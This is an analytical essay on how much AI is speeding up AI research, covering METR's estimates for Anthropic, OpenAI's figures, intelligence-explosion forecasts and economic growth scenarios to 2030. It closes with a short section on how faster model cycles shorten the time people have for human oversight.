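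The true θ may also change as AI takes over more of the work. At first, AI researchers could save a lot of computing power by catching mistakes before an experiment starts and dropping the least promising ideas. Progress could speed up sharply, then slow again once these savings were used up and extra researchers helped less. Better ways of predicting how a method will work in a large model would raise the limit. If AI could learn as much from an experiment a tenth of the size, the same chips could run ten times as many.

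Past spending cannot show how far such savings would go. Ho and Whitfill's proposed experiment with computing budgets would test this more directly, especially if some of the researchers were AI systems.

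## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies use AI throughout their own research, so their records give early evidence of how much slow tasks hold that research back. The records cover the share of research tasks that AI does, how much faster researchers work with its help, and how fast AI improves as a result. A large gain in one of these measures can lead to only a small gain in the next.

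Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding, and AI makes coding ten times faster. A week's work then takes 55% of a week, so the researcher finishes projects 1.8 times as fast. Suppose also that progress in software depends equally on people and on computing power for experiments, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If computing power grows no faster than before, software improves √1.8, or about 1.35, times as fast. If half of AI's past progress came from larger training runs, and those also grow no faster than before, AI as a whole improves only 1.17 times as fast.

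The share of tasks that AI has taken over is also weak evidence of a speedup on its own. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026, for example, does not show whether those tasks had been limiting the pace of research.

### What eight times as much code implies

In the second quarter of 2026, the average contributor to Anthropic's software added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, calculated how much more research this implies. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI speeds up only coding, and that researchers divide their time to get the most research done.

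Let g be how many times faster AI makes each hour of coding, and θ the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work. Then

research speed-up = [½·g^(θ−1) + ½]^(1/(θ−1))

rise in code output = g^θ · (research speed-up)^(1−θ)

If θ is 1, researchers keep coding half the time and their other work stays the same, so code output rises by a factor of g and research speeds up by a factor of √g. Eight times as much code then means 2.8 times as much research. For other values of θ, the table gives the figures that fit an eightfold rise in code.

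| θ between coding and other work | Rise in coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The speed-up hardly depends on θ. If θ is low, extra code adds little, so researchers shift to other work, and an eightfold rise in code output requires coding to have become extremely fast. If θ is high, researchers code for most of the day, so a much smaller gain in output per hour is enough to produce the same rise.

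The figures also suggest that θ is not very low. If it were zero, extra code would be useless without a matching increase in other work. Researchers could at most double that other work, by giving up coding entirely, so code output could at most double too. Kwa thinks it unlikely that coding has become more than 23 times faster or that researchers spend less than 17% of their time on it. If neither is true, θ is above 0.5.

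The share of time researchers originally spent coding matters more. If it was a third instead of half, and θ is 1, the speed-up falls from 2.8 to 2.

Kwa's calculation also treats every line of code as equally useful, but AI tends to write longer programs. In an early 2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If AI makes code 1.8 times as long, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and the speed-up to 2.1. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, suggested that code might be 1.5 times as long and that half of it might have very little value. That would leave a 2.7-fold rise in useful code and a speed-up of 1.6.

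Kwa replies that AI already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025, when code output was 2.5 times its old level, so longer programs cannot explain most of the later rise to eight times. This answers the concern about length well, but it is less convincing about the code's value, since people write more code of marginal use when it takes almost no effort. In the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, 30% more code brought no clear increase in finished projects. Kwa's central estimate is a speed-up of about 2.5 times, and the true figure could well be below 2 if coding were the only work that AI sped up.

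Kwa converts researchers' speed into the pace of AI progress using a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The rule raises the speed-up in labour to the power 0.55 and any speed-up in computing to the power 0.45. If researchers worked 2.5 times as fast, AI progress would be about 1.7 times as fast. They would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double the pace.

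### What researchers report

Researchers' own estimates are much higher. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic's researchers typically said the Claude model of the time made them twice as productive. They put the figure for its successor, Claude Mythos, at about four times. Greenblatt thought the true gain was nearer 1.6 times, enough to speed up AI progress by only about 1.2 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October the average in informal emoji polls of staff was 12 times.

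METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. AI has since improved too much for that result to indicate its current effect, but the trial showed how badly people can judge their own speed. People may also report their speedup on the tasks where AI helps most, and setting up an experiment faster doesn't shorten the training run that follows.

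### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at the models themselves. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR did the work. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly to analyse data.

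The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to them. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. METR compared how fast this number rose after October 2025 with how fast it rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
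|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that it leaves out the choice of which models to include, and that the wider range comes from different assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. Most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about as well as the main analysis. To explain the lower figure with all developers included, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

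Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with clear instructions and results that can be graded. They said a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They based this judgement partly on evidence that outsiders cannot see, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster.

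The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of the research process, and details of bottlenecks, which is the information a growth economist would most want. The public data make some acceleration likely but are not enough to show that the factor is two, so confidence in that number depends largely on confidence in METR.

### Is AI the cause?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, since the total speedup is 1.9 times and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Under their own model, the chance of such a large effect by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

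METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which weakens an explanation Todd found plausible in the spring, when Mythos appeared to be an unusually large model. But METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part at first, in late 2025. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip ideas that took a day or two to implement and now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

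AI also does not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described early signs that it might soon. So far, most of any speed-up has come from AI helping people do research.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments on the forum LessWrong, offered a different explanation in November 2026. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which developers train by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. AI agents were then too weak to have caused this by doing research. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Each company therefore sped up once, at a different time, and Anthropic may simply have been late in getting the full benefit of the same training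 method.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the first half of this argument. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. The second half is harder to assess. METR saw Anthropic's internal data on this kind of training and still thought AI was the main cause of the current pace. It may have had good grounds to reject the explanation, but readers cannot check those grounds.

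The shape of the increase is also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos followed by progress at the old pace. That explanation is much less plausible once the unreleased models are included. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace also fits well. In that case, a bigger model would explain part of the gain and faster research would explain the rest.

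### How much faster would researchers have to be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) separates progress into larger training runs and better software. If each used to contribute half, and training runs grow no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

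Better software in turn depends on both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, the researchers' speed-up must be the square of the software speed-up, or roughly fourfold to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the researchers' speed-up may now be about tenfold.

This is close to the 12 that staff reported, but far above Kwa's 2.5. Part of the gap could be real, because Kwa used data from the spring and counted only the effect on coding. But if researchers in October were working only three or four times as fast as they would without AI, Cotra's reasoning implies that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. Either the pace has less than doubled, or causes other than AI explain more of the acceleration than METR thinks.

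### A comparison with OpenAI

OpenAI publishes similar figures about its own research. In September 2026 it reported 3.1 days of AI agents' work for each day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) explains that a day of agent work means eight hours of running time, so an agent that spends all night on a failed idea adds as much to the figure as one that runs just as long and makes a discovery.

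OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers more of the process, including how researchers spend their time, how much code they change and how many experiments they run. Grendel1209 (*Grendel1209's Shortform*, 2026) read its charts as evidence against METR's conclusion. Researchers' use of coding tools had grown about tenfold since July, and code per contributor had risen about eightfold, as it had at Anthropic. But the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

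One would expect a flat number of experiments if computing power were the bottleneck. But the count misses any improvement in quality, and researchers with more help may choose better experiments or run larger ones. The flat count is a reason to doubt that eight times as much code means anything close to eight times as much progress, though it does not rule out twice as much.

### Why measurement is getting harder

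Until recently, METR's best-known measure of AI ability was the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how this measure began to fail. In early 2026, the estimate for Anthropic's newest model was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could do most of the tasks in the test, and METR had few longer ones that could distinguish it from a better model.

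The same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An apparent acceleration could come partly from models passing through an easy part of the scale.

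*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, adds harder tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of these tasks would take people far longer than any in the original test, and others require judgement. Models kept improving exponentially on some abilities but did worse where judgement mattered. In one task, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

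Deciding what to test is a large part of AI research, so these results help show which tasks remain weak links. They also show that research ideas are harder to evaluate than code, because METR needs its own experts to judge whether an idea is good, whereas a program can check whether code works.

Controlled trials have also become harder to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR's second trial of programmers gave unreliable results. More and more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do tasks without AI. Those who took part probably gained less from AI than those who refused, which makes its effect look too small. Some participants also ran several agents at once, so METR could no longer tell how much time they spent on each task.

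### What a doubled pace would mean for the models

These data show that AI's share of software research (f_S) is well above zero, and they give a rough idea of how fast software is improving. They contain almost no information about AI's share of chip research (f_H), other research (f_A) or production (f_Y). They also aren't enough to estimate the returns to software research (r_S). That would require knowing how much AI has added to research input, and the available estimates of that range from less than 2 to 12.

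If each point on Anthropic's index stands for the same percentage improvement, a straight line on the index means exponential growth, and a doubled pace means a steeper line and faster exponential growth. Growth would be explosive only if the line kept bending upwards.

The next table shows how the pace of progress might change once it is twice its old level. It treats all progress as software progress, with software efficiency tripling each year at the old pace, λ at 1 and r at 0.96, as in the figures for OpenAI. The last row is an example in which each doubling of software efficiency raises its growth rate by 11%.

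| What lies behind the doubling | Pace in 2026 | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single jump, such as one unusually large model | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AI made research more productive once | 2 | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| AI's help grows just fast enough to offset harder ideas | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Feedback outweighs harder ideas | 2 | 3 | 6 |

In the second row, the gain fades quickly as ideas get harder to find. Just to keep the pace at two, research input would have to grow about tenfold a year instead of the earlier 3.2-fold, so in this model AI's contribution has to keep growing. But the pace at OpenAI stayed high after 2024 without much research by AI, so a new training method can apparently have a lasting effect that the equation doesn't capture.

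In the last row, the equations reach infinity after three years. A rise from 2 to 3 would not prove that growth was on this path, because the pace could climb for a while and then fall back once experiments or human judgement became the limit. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

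Published estimates of the speed-up have risen during 2026, but they are poor evidence of a trend because they come from different people using different methods. Greenblatt estimated 1.2 in the spring, Anthropic estimated at least 1.5 in September, and METR's report put it at about 2, with a confidence interval too wide to distinguish a pace of 2 from 2.5. A better test would apply the same index every few months to models inside the company, with new tasks hard enough to challenge them, and check whether a curve predicts the next results better than a straight line. Epoch AI has already compared curves in this way on public data.

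The test would need to account for computing power. If the pace rose only because Anthropic bought chips faster, the cause would be investment, and the gain would last only as long as the spending kept up. If the pace kept rising while computing power grew at its usual rate, that would be much stronger evidence that software was improving itself.

OpenAI could provide another test. Reasoning models have already accelerated its progress, so if they also explain Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI shouldn't expect a second one from them. If the cause is AI's help with research, OpenAI's progress should accelerate again as its agents take over more of the work.

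## How fast a takeoff the models imply

Some forecasters expect that once AI does all the research, progress will speed up by far more than the doubling AI may already have brought about at Anthropic. Forecasts of economic growth differ even more widely, from about 2.4% a year in 2030 to more than 20%. Much of that gap comes from different assumptions about how much work AI will take over, and when.

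### How quick and how large a software explosion could be

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. A year of progress here means AI's gains in a typical recent year from better software and more computing power together, although the explosion would come from software alone.

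The speed of takeoff depends on how much AI speeds up research when it takes over, on the returns to research (r), and on how much room software has left to improve. Suppose, for example, that software efficiency had been tripling every year, as in the figures for language models, or doubling every 7.6 months. AI then takes over all the research and at first makes progress eight times as fast, on a fixed set of chips.

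| | Time for 10 doublings (1,000-fold gain) | Time for 20 doublings (million-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| r = 0.7 | 4.2 years | 86 years |
| r = 1 | 9.5 months | 19 months |
| r = 1.2 | 6 months | 8 months |
| r = 2 | 3.1 months | 3.2 months |

With an r of 0.7, twenty doublings take longer than they would have at the old pace, because the old pace relied on a growing supply of chips and researchers.

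If software accounted for half of past progress, ten doublings equal about three years of AI progress. An r of 1 would then be enough to reach Forethought's lower mark within a year. The higher mark, ten years of progress, would take about 32 doublings, or a four-billion-fold gain. At an r of 1.2 this would take less than nine months, so the main obstacle would be any limit on how far software can improve.

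Nobody knows whether it can. Forethought estimated the limit by asking various people how far efficiency could rise above the human brain's and having others review the answers. The researcher who did this agreed with a critic that the true uncertainty is much larger than the simulation allowed for, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The 20% estimate is therefore much less reliable than the 60% estimate.

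Reaching the limits of software need not end the process either. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, considers the limits of chip technology and chip production separately, because AI could keep improving and building chips after that point.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in 2025. On 10 November 2026 it brought its forecasts forward sharply, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down. They define this as AI so good that a company would choose AI with no human researchers over the world's best human team with no AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had put the chance of this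 happening before 2029 at only 50%. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They reached the date for the superhuman researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | late 2027 |
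| Extend the speed-up that each point of AI capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, at a constant exponential rate | mid-2028 |
| Run the group's own model, keeping only results that match METR's | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods use data from the same company, and some rely on staff's own estimates of their speed-up. In the last method, the model had given such a large speed-up a very low probability, so the runs that pass the filter are unusual and may match the November figure for the wrong reasons. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

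The group's forecasts have been respectable so far, but a little too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. However, they now think the speed-up from AI research is five months ahead of the scenario. If METR's factor of two turned out to be 1.3, which METR said would not surprise it, much of the case for 2027 would disappear.

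### Three scenarios to 2030

None of these forecasts covers economic output. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, works out what different assumptions about AI would mean for the American economy. It assigns no probabilities to its scenarios.

The calculation multiplies the share of tasks that AI can do by how often people use AI for them. In mid-2026 these were roughly 14% and 10%, so people used AI for about 1.4% of all work. The scenarios differ in how far both numbers rise by the start of 2030 and in how much AI raises productivity on each task.

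| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity on that work | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Without AI, growth would be 2%. The modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to that, while growth in the extreme scenario would be faster than any in economic history. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* explains that the extreme scenario would probably require both self-improving AI and quick adoption. Some economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was better understood as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario already understated what the data show.

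The 15.4% growth rate is so high because AI spreads through existing work within a few years. Growth would fall back once AI had spread everywhere, unless AI also kept making each task more productive.

Almost none of the extra growth comes from faster invention. Korinek and colleagues set θ at 0.5 and r at 0.35, and assume that research spending stays the same share of GDP with or without AI. Even in the extreme scenario, research input is only about a third higher by 2030, and the stock of ideas is 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. They regard this as a lower bound, because the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. Any self-improvement by AI enters only through the assumed gains per task. The model also leaves out advances in robots, which is the main reason it stops at 2030.

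Korinek is also one of the four economists behind the simulation in which growth becomes infinite after about six years. He has put the automation of AI research at "as little as three years", according to *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026). The two models are compatible because the simulation shows what happens if AI research feeds back into itself with no bottlenecks, while the other model covers AI's spread through office work and excludes that feedback.

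Older forecasts often assumed that AI's boost to research would raise growth permanently. Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) includes one in which AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive. Since they do about 60% of the work, output rises by 18% over ten years. The forecast also adds one percentage point to annual growth permanently, because researchers are cognitive workers too. Over twenty years, the extra growth alone raises output by 22%. But if r is a third, a one-off 30% rise in research effort eventually raises the level of technology by only about 9%, after which growth returns to its old rate.

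### Jones's decades and Epoch AI's thresholds

In the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Charles Jones, a co-author of the Anthropic scenarios, describes two possible futures over the next 25 to 30 years. In the first, AI speeds up software, then AI research, then science, and then designs robots that can do nearly all physical work. In the second, AI is the latest in a line of technologies that have kept American growth near 2% for 150 years. Ideas get harder to find within each technology, so growth would have slowed without electricity and computers. AI could therefore matter a great deal without changing the growth rate.

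Jones expects something in between, with growth accelerating only when machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. It could then exceed 5% a year. In Conversable Economist's interpretation, Jones predicts modest effects for a decade or two.

Jones and Korinek now work for Anthropic, which has an interest in how people see AI's economic prospects. Korinek leads its research on transformative AI. Jones, on leave from Stanford, has been on its paid staff since 30 June 2026. Anthropic approached him after he had finished the article. Their published numbers are, if anything, more cautious than those of Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, who has spoken of growth of 10% to 15% a year.

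In a 2023 review, Epoch AI economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed nine arguments against expecting growth roughly ten times as fast as today's, including regulation and physical bottlenecks. They judged most of the arguments unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that such growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

In Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks, according to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*. Growth above 30% a year, which Epoch AI calls "explosive", requires automating 50% to 70% of tasks. GATE includes weak links, since its elasticity of substitution is below 1, but how long they hold growth back depends on the elasticity's exact value.

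These results seem less outlandish when compared with the Anthropic scenarios. In the extreme scenario, AI is involved in 30% of all work and growth is 15%. The models measure slightly different things, but in both, AI taking over about a third of work leads to double-digit growth. The disagreement is mainly about whether that could happen by 2030, or even by 2040.

### Five assumptions

Moll and Imas (2026) argue in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that it probably won't. Ben Moll was among the economists who commented on the Anthropic paper, and Alex Imas works at Google DeepMind. They are "extremely bullish" about AI's capabilities. They agree that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth, because investment no longer runs into a shortage of workers when machines replace labour, but they doubt that the real economy will meet the model's conditions for this.

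They suggest thinking about levels instead of growth rates. At 4.7% growth a year, people become twice as rich in 15 years. At 16.6%, they become ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling in 15 years requires 6.1% a year for the remaining ten.

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years needs five assumptions to hold together:

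1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
5. Technology itself grows explosively because AI automates research.

They offer 4% to 5% a year as a more reasonable baseline, but stress that it is not a forecast. They have also bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year up to 2033. Winning the bet would not prove their main claim, since they would also win if growth reached 12%.

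The fifth assumption looks unnecessary for at least a few years of double-digit growth, though the other four are harder to drop. The extreme Anthropic scenario reaches 15% growth with almost no contribution from research, and Trammell and Korinek found that fully automating production could raise growth dramatically by itself.

The next table sets the forecasts side by side. A dash means that no single value applies.

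| Forecast | What AI does, and when | θ | r | What limits growth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | All AI software research, no date | – | around 1, very uncertain | Room left to improve software | 60% chance of over 3 years of AI progress in one |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI research in 2027, perhaps all office work before 2028 | – | – | A deliberate slowdown | No GDP forecast |
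| Davidson and colleagues | All software research and 5% of other tasks, at once | 1 | 1 for software, 5 for chips, 0.32 elsewhere | Nothing in the equations | Infinite growth after about 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues | 4%, 12% or 30% of work by 2030 | 0.5 | 0.35 | No new robots, slow adoption | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% growth in 2030 |
| Jones | Nearly all tasks, over decades | below 1 | about a third | Tasks left to people | Modest at first, later perhaps over 5% |
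| Epoch AI (GATE) | 30% of tasks, or 50% to 70% | below 1 | – | Tasks left to people | Over 20%, or over 30% |
| Moll and Imas | Uneven automation over 10 to 15 years | – | – | Demand, messy jobs, scarce materials | 4% to 5% |

### Why it matters what people buy

The second assumption is about demand. Suppose an economy produces only software and nursing care. AI writes the software, and software output doubles every year. People do all the nursing, and the amount of care stays the same. At first, households spend half their money on each.

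Households want more software, but they will buy twice as much only if its price falls a lot. If the elasticity of substitution between software and nursing is 0.5, the price of software relative to nursing has to fall to a quarter of its old level. Buying twice as much at a quarter of the price halves their spending on software relative to nursing.

GDP growth weights each good's growth by its share of spending. As software's share shrinks, each further doubling of software output adds less to GDP growth.

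| Year | Software produced | Nursing produced | Software's share of spending | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 5 | 32 | 1 | 3% | 3% |

Software output grows as fast in the fifth year as in the first, but GDP growth falls from 33% to 3%, and GDP never quite doubles. This is the weak-link argument again, applied to buyers' preferences instead of a production process. It holds even if AI can do every step of making software.

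Nursing stands for anything people want that AI does not fully produce. Moll and Imas list messy jobs, goods that need scarce physical inputs, and "relational goods", where customers want to deal with a person. Better robots could shorten the list, but they would not change customers' preference for dealing with a person.

### New goods, moving workers and investment

The example makes several assumptions that limit growth. If the elasticity of substitution between the two goods were 1, households would keep spending half their money on software, and GDP would grow by 41% every year. Programmers could also retrain as nurses. If they were half the workforce and just as good at nursing, GDP could quadruple instead of doubling, as in the earlier two-task example.

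Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion for 65 American industries. The drag from slow industries stays small if buyers switch readily enough to products that have become cheap, or if workers and capital can move freely between industries. But they expect AI to add at most 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. They therefore show that demand need not prevent a moderate boom, but not that it could sustain an explosive one.

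AI can also invent new kinds of products, such as private tutors or treatments for ageing. If these kept the AI-made share of spending at a third, and the output of AI-made goods still doubled every year, GDP would grow by about 26% a year. New products would have to arrive very quickly, though, because the old ones in the example lose more than half of their share between the first year and the third.

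Computing offers some evidence on this. It brought the internet, smartphones and much else that nobody could buy in 1970, yet businesses spend a smaller share of their income on computers than they did in the 1990s boom. At today's share of 3%, even doubling computing output every year would add only about two percentage points to growth. AI may add more, since it can be used in far more kinds of work than earlier computers could.

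Demand can come from firms as well as households. If AI and robots can build data centres, power stations and more robots, firms will buy them, and that investment counts towards GDP just as consumption does. An economy could grow fast for years by building machines that build machines. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes an estimate that assumes AI companies' investment plans are a rational response to what they expect. On that assumption, the plans imply that GDP in 2030 will be 5 to 58 percentage points higher than it would otherwise be. Windfall Trust treats 5 as the most useful figure because the higher ones assume further productivity booms. The companies may also be wrong about what their investments will earn.

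Investment requires savings. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports on a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which automation leads to one of these two growth rates, depending on how saving responds. The Anthropic scenarios are also sensitive to the supply of capital. In the extreme one, the gain in GDP by 2030 is 21% if capital expands slowly and 43% if it expands freely.

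That scenario also illustrates the third assumption. Total labour income hardly changes while capital income rises by 81%, so owners of capital, or firms that want to invest, would have to buy nearly all the extra output. Korinek and colleagues leave out the possibility that weak demand could slow growth, so their model cannot show whether there would be enough buyers.

New goods and investment together make a few years of very fast growth plausible. They are a weaker reason to expect decades of it, because most machines are worth building only if someone eventually wants what they produce.

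### Capability ahead of GDP

These authors disagree far more about GDP than about AI progress. Moll and Imas think an explosion in capabilities has already begun. In the faster of his two scenarios, which he calls speculative, Jones considers it possible that within about ten years AI will do almost everything a good worker can do on a computer. Kapoor and colleagues also expect rapid progress but slow effects.

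A rough calculation with the Anthropic model's assumptions shows how far productivity gains could lag behind AI's capabilities. Suppose AI became able to do all cognitive work tomorrow, about 62% of all work, and made each task 2.2 times as productive. Productivity across the economy would rise by about 3% if people still used AI only 10% of the time, and by around 18% if they used it 60% of the time. Korinek likewise says in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that even amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

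Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI will be able to do more work than even the extreme scenario assumes, which is half of all work by 2030. Their forecast could still come true in an economy that looked fairly ordinary. If AI could do all cognitive work in 2028 but people used it for only a fifth of that work in 2030, it would be involved in about 12% of all work, the same share as in the substantial scenario, where growth is 5.4%.

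Research done by AI could close the gap by producing new technology for the rest of the economy. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that it could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. A century of growth at 1.3% a year multiplies technology by 3.6. With λ at 1 and β at 3, making that much progress in five years would take about 240 times today's research effort for all five years. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI were as efficient as the human brain, the chips available in early 2026 could have run as many AI researchers as there were human ones. If the stock of chips kept growing at its recent rate, it would take between six and seven years to run 240 times as many. Better software could shorten this considerably, and slow experiments could lengthen it.

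Korinek told Cole that AI production has by some measures grown by more than 2,000% a year, but that its effect on growth, productivity and unemployment does not yet show up in national statistics. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, likewise find that American productivity growth has stayed close to its historical average while investment in AI has surged. They consider this consistent with the early part of a productivity J-curve.

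GDP is also an awkward measure of AI's economic effects. It counts the cost of a data centre straight away but can miss productivity gains that spill over to other businesses, so IMF (2026) describes it as overstating AI's immediate contribution and understating its wider effect. A construction boom could therefore raise growth before AI has made most businesses more productive. Later, if competition drives the price of a service such as legal advice close to zero, people may get far more of it while its contribution to GDP shrinks.

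## What this means for human oversight

The long wait for complements delayed economic gains, but it also gave people time to adapt. Electric motors took 45 years to replace steam engines in American factories, so lawmakers, insurers and engineers could study the first electric factories before most workers had seen one. Human oversight of AI, in which people check, approve, correct or stop what AI systems do, also needs this kind of time.

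In the ten-year illustration, faster programming removed 3.6 years of the wait for a new use of AI, but the six years of installing equipment, reorganising and getting approval remained. A hospital regulator would therefore keep most of the time it used to have. People overseeing AI research inside AI companies lose the most time, because that research runs largely on chips that are already in place, at companies already organised around AI, and no regulator has to approve each step.

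Suppose outside reviewers need four months to assess a model. If the company builds a new model every eight months, the reviewers finish while the one they assessed is still the company's best. If it builds one every two months, it has built two more by the time they report. Brinsa points out that the public may hear of a model only after it has helped build the next one.

The company itself may also notice an acceleration late. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of Anthropic's prospectus. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had happened before.

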